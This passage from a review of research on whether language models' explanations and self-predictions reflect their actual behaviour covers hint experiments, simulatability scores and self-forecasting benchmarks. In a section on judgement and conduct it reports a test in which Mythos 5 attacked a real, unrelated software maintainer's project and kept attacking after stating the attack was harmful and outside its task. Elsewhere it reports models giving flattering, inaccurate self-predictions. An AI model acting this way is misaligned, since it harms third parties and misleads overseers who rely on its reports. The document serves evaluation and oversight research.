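An omission can still leave a reader badly informed. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate-history timeline with Woodrow Wilson as a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of them, it used its chain of thought to plan the timeline's geopolitics and never discussed how to portray him. When the researchers replaced Wilson's name with a fictional one, the peace-seeking version appeared in only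 3 of 30 responses. The chain of thought may have accurately described how the model built the timeline, but a reader could not have predicted from it that the model would ignore the central request.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have mistaken much incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network, so some omissions are unavoidable. In their own hint experiments on three small models, at least 80 percent of the influenced chains of thought left out the hint. They then drew 128 samples per question and asked how likely it was that at least one of $k$ explanations would mention it. If $n$ samples switched to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mentioned the hint, the estimate for one question is

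$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at $k = 16$, but the other two models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made hardly any difference for hints in metadata or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the omissions of the professor's opinion are mostly incompleteness, since the model sometimes mentions the professor.

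That reading is generous because a model that mentioned the hint in one of every eight explanations would score 0.88 at $k = 16$, yet most users read only one explanation. Lack of space doesn't fully explain the omissions, because Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Zaman and Srivastava have a better argument, from a test that replaces the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis. In many settings, this changed more than 20 percent of the answers whose reasoning hadn't mentioned the hint, and in one setting it changed 60 percent. The reasoning therefore affected those answers. But a hint can lead a model to write a one-sided argument, which can then determine the answer. A reader would see real steps in the process without learning why they all favored the same answer.

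### Predicting answers from explanations

Counterfactual simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. Leaving a cause out of the explanation lowers the score only if it makes those predictions worse. The measure also works without planted hints, which is an advantage if capable models become harder to sway, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) expect in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. However, the medical results suggest that hints still worked well on some closed models.

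Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models yes/no decisions based on real datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. Each model answered and explained itself. Another model, the predictor, then had to guess the first model's answer about a second case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the average accuracy of the predictors, the normalised simulatability gain is

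$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, for instance, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent, which means the explanations removed 30 percent of the errors. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

All 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, had positive scores, from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The raw accuracy gains were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Averaged over models, the gain was 42.8 percent on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

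Random variation in the models' answers limits the highest possible score. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two open models by sampling their answers repeatedly. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6 percent against an estimated maximum of 77.8 percent, and Gemma-3-27B scored 34.9 percent against 91.0 percent. The explanations must therefore have left out much useful information, or the predictors failed to use it.

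Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5.8 to 15.1 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men. It apparently based its choices on the victims' gender, which it had not mentioned, rather than on the principle it cited. The model answered each version only once, so the reversal could be due to chance, though Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

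A plausible explanation might help a predictor regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. The models' own explanations helped the predictor more in all five families, by 1.7 NSG points for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 for GPT-5. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision criteria.

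The advantage is small compared with the benefit of any competent explanation. For GPT-5, the NSG was 35.9 percent with its own explanations and 31.7 percent with those of other models, so the other models' explanations provided 88 percent of the benefit. In the other families the share was 91 to 95 percent. The explaining models also had less information than the strict outside-observer control requires, since they saw one answer and no record of how the model they were explaining had decided other cases. They might close the gap if they had that record.

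Karvonen and colleagues got a much less favourable result with the open-ended prompts in CHIVE. They gave explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. Before the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations did not improve the predictions. After training, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

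Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the kind of behaviour tested. A decision about heart disease depends on a few listed features, and a sensible explanation of how they matter will often be right. CHIVE selects behaviour that the screening model flagged as unexpected, so a sensible explanation is more likely to be wrong. Developers most need explanations for unexpected behaviour.

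In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to an edited version, with and without seeing its explanation. With the explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because the explanation contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

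The benefit depended on how the researchers had built the edited questions.

| How the edited question differs | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76 | 82 |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76 | 80 |
| Reverses an assumption | 36 | 40 |
| Changes a quantifier, such as "all" to "some" | 82 | 84 |
| GPT-4 wrote it freely | 46 | 47 |
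| Llama 3.3 wrote it freely | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5 wrote it freely | 56 | 54 |

Each row covers only 100 questions. If the two sets of predictions were independent, even the largest gain, 6 points, would be about one standard error, so the ranking of the rows could easily be noise. The baseline differences are much larger and easier to trust. People already predicted GPT-4's answers well when the edit changed little, so explanations could improve those predictions less.

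Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors and found large average gains of about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These predictors could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from explanations making them answer more often. The best type of edit also depended on the predictor. A study that uses one type of edited question and one predictor can therefore make the same explanations look useful or useless, depending on which it uses.

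### Asking a model to change its own answer

A researcher can also have the model propose the edit. In a counterfactual self-explanation, the model classifies a text, then rewrites it as little as possible so that the classification would change. The rewrite is a claim about what the classification depends on, and the researcher can check it by having the model classify the new text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out that this second classification has to happen in a new conversation, because seeing the first one could bias the model.

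*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on ten open models from two older families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one statement followed from another. The table gives the flip rate, which is the share of rewrites that changed the verdict, for seven of the models with the basic prompt.

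| Model | Film reviews, flip rate (%) | Statement pairs, flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3B | 43.7 | 20.7 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 93.7 |

The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The highest rate in the study was 96.5 percent, for Llama 8B on film reviews, when the original verdict stayed in the conversation while the model wrote its edit.

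Kalyvas and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models are better at finding what their own decisions depend on, but a simpler explanation is that these models are better at writing a positive review. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would flip the verdict of any competent classifier, and the study has no control in which another model writes the edits. Part of each rewrite may also have been unnecessary, since Qwen 72B's edits to film reviews averaged 22 percent of the text's length.

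In one variation, the researchers asked models to list the words behind their verdict and then change only those words. In most settings, this produced smaller edits that overlapped more with the passages people had marked as important. The edits did not flip the verdict more reliably, and for Qwen 72B on film reviews the rate fell from 94.0 to 82.9 percent. The listed words were a worse guide to that model's behaviour there, even though they looked like better reasons to a human reader.

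### Whether prompts are stable enough for these tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on edited inputs are poorly suited to language models. The tests depend on a model treating similar prompts alike unless its reasoning differs. But a language model's answers also vary from run to run and with details as small as a comma. If the answer changes after an experimenter removes a feature the model cited, the change may be unrelated to that feature.

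This is a good reason not to rely on a single edit and a single response. But researchers can measure the instability with repeated samples and control edits, and give weight to a cited feature only if editing it has a much larger effect than typos and paraphrases do. Herrewijnen and colleagues ask researchers to measure sensitivity to prompts as a separate source of variation, so their objection is best read as a demand for better controls.

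Young's experiments don't meet that demand. Each model answered each prompt once, and any switch to the hinted answer counted as the hint's effect, although a model whose answers varied between two options might have switched after any added sentence. This probably matters little for most of the hints, which changed between 20 and 45 percent of answers on average, depending on the model. Accidental switches to one particular wrong option are unlikely to account for most of those changes. But the visual hint, which only moved the target answer to position A, changed about 3 percent of answers, and accidental switches could account for much of that.

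Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that asking a model to explain a decision can change that decision. An experimenter can check for this by comparing the model's answers with and without the request.

Features of a prompt don't always act independently, which is also a problem that control edits can't solve. For example, Gemma made its mistake about the `randomNum` function in about 87 percent of responses. Renaming only `max` cut the error rate to about 17 percent, and renaming only `min` cut it to about 7 percent. Each name seems responsible for nearly the whole mistake because the mistake mostly depends on having both. An explanation attributing the mistake to `max` alone would pass a test that edited only `max`.

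When a model has two sufficient reasons for an answer, removing either one doesn't change the answer, so an experimenter who edits one feature at a time would wrongly reject both. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may still predict a text's sentiment after someone removes every word that expresses it, perhaps because it relies on prior knowledge. The experimenter can look for backup reasons by editing features in combination, but the number of prompts grows quickly. Ten features that can each be present or absent make 1,024 versions.

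## Does a model predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can?

Besides asking a model to explain answers it has already given, developers want it to forecast its behaviour, such as how often it would break a company's rules if a customer kept insisting. To apply the outside-observer control to a forecast, researchers measure how often the behaviour occurs and check whether the model predicted this more accurately than an outsider with the same information. The outsider may be a person, another language model, or an average of how other models behave. The model's forecast is evidence of privileged access only to the extent that it is more accurate than the outsider's.

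Even a model with no self-knowledge will beat an outsider that has seen less of the model's behaviour or is worse at forecasting, so the margin between them is only informative if the outsider is a good predictor. A good safeguard is to have two models predict both themselves and each other. If one is just the better forecaster, it should predict both models more accurately than the other does, whereas privileged access should make each model the better predictor of its own behaviour.

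### Models trained to predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues concluded that the models they tested had privileged access to their own behaviour. As Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) describe the experiment in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Binder and colleagues trained models on questions about their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of the output would be. They trained other models on the same facts about those responses, but the first models predicted their own responses better than the other models did.

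The second character of an answer is a good target for testing self-prediction, because general knowledge about AI assistants is little help in guessing it. A model can get it right by working out what it would answer and reading off the character, which Blandfort and Pawar call self-simulation. This counts as privileged access, since another model given the same prompt may answer differently. But self-simulation only helps with a specific prompt, and a developer who has the prompt can simply run it on the model.

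Song and colleagues point out that the models needed training before they showed strong signs of self-knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. They also doubt that the comparison isolates introspection. Two models trained on different text differ in many ways, and a model's predictions may match its own answers because the same tendencies shape both. A model's advantage in predicting itself also depends on the task. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder's group found no such advantage when GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B predicted the effect of planted hints.

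### Comparing a model with its near-twins

Song and colleagues tested for privileged access without any extra training, in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They chose grammar because a model's behaviour there has a direct measure. Given two sentences that differ in one respect, $S_1$ grammatical and $S_2$ not, the model's preference is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2),$$

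where $P$ is the probability the network assigns to the whole sentence. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and computed a second preference, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, from the probabilities of the possible replies. They used eight wordings and, where a question showed both sentences, averaged over the two orders.

All the models did better than chance by both methods, so they could understand the questions. But a model's probabilities and its own replies often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa between the two was only about 0.25, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

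A low figure doesn't rule out privileged access, because a model's replies might still match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. The researchers therefore correlated each model's $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ with every model's $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ on 294 sentence pairs that at least some models had judged differently. They expected high correlations between similar models whether or not either could introspect. Privileged access should raise the correlation further when both measures come from the same model.

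A model's replies predicted its own probabilities about as well as they predicted those of the models most closely related to it, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. Only pairs of unrelated models did significantly worse than a model paired with itself. A second experiment, on which word should come next in a text, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

This is a strong objection to any study whose outsider is a very different model, but the evidence for it has gaps. Only the OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, came in versions with different random starting points, so the closest comparison depends on fairly small models. The study also tests access to only one internal quantity, the probability of a sentence. Song and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to answer questions about grammar is real but separate from the knowledge it uses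 to assign probabilities. A model that can't report that knowledge might still be able to report something else.

### Describing a tendency acquired in training

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to do things such as write insecure code, then asked the models about their behaviour. Song and colleagues report that the models could describe the new tendency, for instance "The code I write is insecure".

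Unlike many self-reports, this one changed when what it described changed. That doesn't settle whether the model has privileged access, because an outsider who read the fine-tuning examples could also say that the code was insecure. A fairer comparison would be with a second model trained to *predict* that the first one writes insecure code. Asking the fine-tuned model about other AI systems would also help. If it said that their code was insecure too, the training might have changed its beliefs about code in general.

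### Predicting behaviour across many situations

Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves*, published in September 2026, is the broadest test so far. It covers 12 models from six labs, counting three frontier models twice, once with reasoning and once without. Three of its nine evaluations use MMLU exam subjects to measure how often a model answers correctly, how often it abandons a correct answer under pushback, and how often it picks a wrong answer that earns more points. A fourth measures demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole. The other five cover lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool, breaking an airline's rules, handing a customer to a human agent, and extreme scenarios involving blackmail or leaks.

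Each evaluation splits into conditions, such as exam subjects. For condition $i$, let $y_i$ be the measured behaviour rate and $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted one. The score is the correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

which is 1 when predictions rise and fall exactly in line with behaviour and near 0 when they are unrelated. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere, as Llama-3.3-70B did when it said it would never give way to pushback, scores 0. The correlation ignores the overall level, so a model that predicted exactly half the true rate everywhere would still score 1. Blandfort and Pawar measured that kind of bias separately.

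Even a perfect forecaster would score below 1, because the measured rates contain sampling error. The researchers estimated how well two repeated measurements would agree and used the square root of that reliability as the noise ceiling. They dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5. They chose the question wording using one set of conditions, fixed their main claims in advance, and scored the predictions once on held-out conditions.

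| Information given | What the predictor estimates | Mean correlation | Median share of the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | Its own behaviour | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | Its own behaviour | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model's behaviour, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the predictor | 0.28 | 0.34 |
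| Exact test items | Its own behaviour | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Exact test items | Other models' behaviour, each predicting itself, averaged | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | No question asked | 0.53 | 0.69 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within sampling error, so the general question did as well as the personal one. The comparison with the 0.35 for other models slightly disadvantages the model being tested, because the 0.35 comes from an average of several answers, which contains less random error than a single answer. When Blandfort and Pawar avoided this problem by comparing models one pair at a time, a model's answers correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

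Models had no special advantage in predicting their own behaviour from a record of it. In a development test, six models each read every model's record and predicted the rest of that model's behaviour. They scored 0.24 on their own records and 0.25 on the others'.

Perhaps the models behaved too similarly for self-knowledge to help. If all models find the same exam subjects hard, an outsider will predict any of them well. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of the measurable variation that was specific to a model as $1 - (r_{\text{pool}}/c)^2$, where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average and $c$ is the noise ceiling. This share was only about 4 percent for exam accuracy but about 97 percent for breaking the airline's rules.

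This makes the airline evaluations the most interesting. The personal question scored higher than the general one there, with correlations of 0.11 versus −0.09 for breaking rules and 0.22 versus 0.02 for handing over to a human. But each correlation uses only seven conditions, and other models' answers about themselves did just as well, at 0.24 and 0.21. The models also saw only the start of each conversation, so they had to guess how a long exchange would develop. Demographic bias is a cleaner test, because the models saw everything that defined each condition and about three quarters of the variation was specific to individual models. The personal and general questions tied there at 0.26.

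One result is consistent with some self-knowledge. After accounting for how other models behave on average, a model's predictions from the exact items still had a small correlation with its behaviour (0.12, 95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.20). But this could also come from the model reading the items in a way the other models had not. To check, the researchers took the difference between each model's answer about itself and its answer about AI agents in general, and compared it with how far the model's behaviour departed from the average. If the models had self-knowledge, the two should be correlated, but the correlations were −0.03 and 0.05 in two versions of the test, and both intervals included zero.

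The three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed no clear improvement over smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is too wide to exclude a modest gain from scale. Where they did predict their own behaviour better, they also predicted other models better.

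### Why first-person answers are flattering

Models made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves. When models were shown the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them.

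Part of the explanation is that "Would you give in?" calls for a statement of policy, while "How often would an AI assistant give in?" calls for an estimate. Models often answer the first question by saying they would not, which counts as a rate of exactly zero. In a development test that used only descriptions, 72 percent of first-person answers were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of answers to the general question.

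A model's predictions about itself also depend on how bad the behaviour sounds. A Gemini model predicted that it would choose high-scoring exam answers 75 percent of the time, on average, when asked in general terms. Its prediction fell to zero when the wording made clear that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

A model might know its true tendencies but conceal them. Blandfort and Pawar tested for this with the list experiment, a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. The model sees a list of behaviours and says how many of them it would do, but not which ones. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item gives an estimated rate for that item without the model having to admit to it. Across four evaluations, these estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. A slang version of the question produced a useful pattern of admissions,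 but only for one model on one evaluation. Models therefore don't seem to be hiding much self-knowledge behind the flattering rates they report. A developer who can't measure a behaviour directly can ask the model about AI agents in general, which is at least as accurate as asking it about itself and less biased.

### Training on a record changes the record

If a model can't accurately report its own tendencies, developers could perhaps fine-tune it to do so, but the training may also change those tendencies. Suppose a model agrees with a certain kind of statement 83 percent of the time, and developers fine-tune it to report that figure. The fine-tuning changes the same network that produces the agreement, so afterwards the model might agree only 70 percent of the time. Its answer of 83 percent would then match the training data but not its current behaviour. Developers could measure the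 new behaviour and train again, but each round may change the behaviour again.

Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models and a behaviour that varies a lot between them. They measured how much more often a model endorses something when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". Before training, the correlation between the models' predictions of this gap and the real gap ranged from −0.17 to 0.76. After training, it was above 0.7 for all four. But the training also changed the gap itself, by 0.27 on average for Llama-3.3-70B and by 0.04 to 0.12 for the others.

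Some of the apparent gains on other tests did not come from self-knowledge. On the demographic-bias evaluation, the trained Llama's self-reports improved by 0.22. Predictions based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.13, because the training had made Llama more like those models. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect something specific to Llama. The corresponding figure for Gemma-4-31B was 0.29, so the training did teach some models something about themselves, but the gains didn't carry over consistently to self-reports about exam accuracy or giving way to pushback.

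Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's training method, using 30,000 questions about single responses. Llama's accuracy on new categories rose from 46 to 74 percent, and Qwen3-30B's from 34 to 70 percent. The trained models barely improved at predicting their rates of behaviour across many situations, and Llama's average correlation rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network already computes its response to a prompt as it processes that prompt, so training only has to connect this computation to a report, whereas the network doesn't compute a rate across many situations during any single response. Their experiments didn't look inside the models to test this hypothesis.

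### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen and colleagues used a different kind of training data, taken from CHIVE's experiments. Each question showed a model its own transcript, described an edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change a particular behaviour. The measured result served as the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. They then tested both models on planted hints, which were not in the training data, by asking each model whether removing the hint would change its answer.

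| Model and hint | Untrained: "yes" when the hint mattered / did not (%) | Trained (%) | Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same transcript (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100 / 100 | 82 / 9 | 67 / 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hints | 99 / 99 | 83 / 53 | 75 / 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 32 / 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hints | 19 / 1 | 45 / 1 | 62 / 3 |

Training clearly helped. Before training, the small model nearly always said yes and the large one nearly always said no, so users could learn little from their answers. Both trained models also improved on new CHIVE questions, including some from a different source of prompts, where they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outsider with no special training on these models.

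To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions about Qwen, and trained both again on the same number of questions about Llama. Both models saw the same transcripts and evidence. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did find privileged access with these two models in a setting with planted hints, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. The advantage may be fragile, or it may take more data to appear on varied prompts. With one kind of hint, a model can quickly learn how often the hint works, and any private information can then improve its predictions. With thousands of different behaviours, both models may still have been learning the general patterns when training stopped.

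Behavioural drift probably doesn't explain the null result. In a separate run, the researchers penalised Qwen3-8B whenever its ordinary responses moved away from those of the original model. Its behaviour stayed almost unchanged, but its predictions didn't improve.

Access to a reasoning trace may explain why Mayne and colleagues found a small same-model advantage for explanations, which seems to conflict with these results. A model that explains its answer afterwards may draw on the trace that led to it, and even a few details from that trace would help a predictor. A model from another family that reached the same answer through different reasoning would not have those details. In Karvonen's test, both models read the same transcript, without hidden reasoning, and the advantage disappeared.

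The tasks differ too, since Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across families of situations, not for an explanation of one decision. Giving the other model the full reasoning trace before it writes its explanation would help separate these possibilities. If the advantage vanished, it came from the trace, but privileged access would be a better explanation if it remained.

### Judgement and conduct

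A model can also judge an action correctly and take it anyway. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity test that the institute, a British government research body, ran in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, but caused no real-world harm. During the test, the model described the people it targeted as simulated, which raised the question of whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real.

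*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full technical report, answers this with a prompt-editing experiment. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their transcript with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet connection was real. From each edited summary, they had the model resume the task with a simulated internet in some runs, and answer direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of its task in others.

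After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. A section telling the model not to attack had far more effect than the evidence. When the researchers added that section too, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 samples, which is still worrying after an explicit ban.

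The questions were about harm and permission, not about what Mythos 5 would do, so it may still have been able to predict that it would attack. But a developer who took "this would harm a real person" to mean "I wouldn't do it" would have been wrong every time. This gap between judgement and conduct is in one way more troubling than a poor forecast, because the model's stated judgement was correct but had no measurable effect on what it did.

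Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but it showed more signs of suspecting an alignment test, so its restraint may not carry over to ordinary use.

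Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked access to the training details needed to test this. The models' chains of thought are consistent with a simpler possibility, that a direct question brings up a concern the models otherwise don't consider. Depending on the model, 43 to 89 percent of the runs that ended in an attack contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

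## Estimating beliefs and decision weights from many responses

As well as asking a chatbot directly, researchers can estimate what drives its behaviour from many responses, without assuming that any single one is accurate. They write down a statistical model with an unobserved quantity, such as the weight of price in the chatbot's choices, and find the value that best fits all the responses. They can then compare this estimate with the chatbot's description of itself.

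### Fitting weights to choices

Choice regression estimates how much each feature of an option affects a decision. The researcher shows a model many pairs of options, such as two flats that differ in size and noise, and records which one it picks. Social scientists call this a conjoint experiment when they run it on people. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that researchers can estimate the effect of each attribute because they set the attributes at random. In real listings, large flats tend to cost more, so an apparent preference for small flats could be a preference for cheap ones. Setting size and price at random removes this correlation.

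For each attribute $i$, let $d_i$ be option A's value minus option B's, divided by the attribute's range. The logistic model gives the probability of choosing A as

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_k d_k)}},$$

and the researcher looks for the weights $w_i$ that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose the weights are 2 for size and −1 for noise, and flat A is larger by half the range and noisier by a fifth of it. The sum is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.2 = 0.8$, so the model picks flat A about 69 percent of the time.

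The absolute strength of the weights means little by itself because it depends on the sampling temperature. Halving the temperature doubles the sum to 1.6 and raises the probability to 83 percent, but size still matters exactly twice as much as noise. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that when the temperature is unknown, sampled choices identify the ratio of two weights but not their absolute strength, because many combinations of strength and temperature predict the same choices.

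### Asking models for weights that researchers chose

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used choice regression to check what models say about their own priorities. They gave each of 100 named characters a type of purchase, such as a condo for Macbeth, and five random weights between −100 and 100. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices per character. The examples showed which option the character preferred but never the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the models could not use common sense to guess his preferences.

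After the fine-tuning, each model made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers fitted weights to those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model to consider a choice and state how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without giving its decision. The model therefore couldn't infer its weights from its own earlier choices. The table shows the correlations between the reported and fitted weights, including those after a second round of training on examples of correct reports.

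| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights fitted to choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Fitted weights and the original model's guesses, with no fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fitted weights and stated weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Fitted and stated weights for new characters, before that training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
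| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The top row measures whether the models learned the preferences. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a later study with the same design, calls this decision performance and uses "faithfulness" only for the match between fitted and stated weights. The distinction matters because a model could learn the intended weights badly and still describe accurately what it does.

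A correlation of 0.54 means that the fine-tuned GPT-4o's reports accounted for only about 29 percent of the variation in its fitted weights. The original model's guesses accounted for about 1 percent, however, so the fine-tuned model's reports reflected more than general knowledge.

For the second round, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to state the weights of half the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The training treated the intended weights as correct, although these differed slightly from the weights the models had actually learned. A model that recited every intended weight would therefore have scored only 0.84 or 0.87, so the actual scores of 0.74 and 0.75 are not far below the most this training could produce. The best result the researchers know of for people is about 0.80.

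The gains carried over to 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had never set, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. This is the most useful result for a developer, who wants to know about priorities that nobody deliberately gave the model. It is also harder to interpret, because common sense can help the models answer these questions, and the training may have only taught them to use the scale from −100 to 100 better. If another model's guesses about the same characters improved just as much after similar training, the gain would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

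*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in its field, but points out that the models may have retrieved a stored fact. While learning to choose low ceilings for Macbeth, a model could also have learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings. It could then report that fact without any access to how it makes the decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule out this explanation.

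The original model is also a weak outside comparison, because it was not trained on the 5,000 choices. An outsider with those choices could recover the weights by regression. A fairer test would use the two fine-tuned models, which were trained on identical examples, and check whether each model's reports match its own fitted weights better than the other's.

### Behaving as if a feature matters

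Fitted weights are only useful if they predict a model's choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), four small or medium-sized models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products described by four attributes. Weights fitted to their choices predicted 80.4 percent of choices on new pairs. When asked which attribute had mattered most, the models named the one with the largest fitted contribution only 61 percent of the time.

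Some of these mismatches are close calls. The model's answer disagreed with the regression 42 percent of the time when two attributes contributed almost equally, but 11 percent of the time when one was clearly ahead. Freedman and Toni tested which attribute mattered more in the disagreements by removing each one from the prompt. Removing the attribute picked by the regression changed the choice more often, in 59.2 percent of all 314 disagreements across three settings, close calls included, compared with 36 percent for the attribute the model had named.

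Weights fitted in one context may not hold in another. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a small treat, others as a routine replacement. According to the theory of human choice they were testing, a treat makes people care less about price and more about quality.

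Every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested pleasure, on average more than twice as often, which resembles the human pattern. But for the ten models whose decision weights the researchers could fit, the price and quality weights both moved in the predicted direction in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue. Someone who looked only at the choice rates would have inferred a change in priorities that mostly did not happen in the predicted form.

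Sun and colleagues take a larger weight to mean only that a model "behaves as if a feature is more important for choice". The regression doesn't show that the network stores a number for price, multiplies it by the price difference and adds the result to a total. Other processes could produce the same choices, and the researchers expect finding the real one to take probes, steering or other mechanistic methods.

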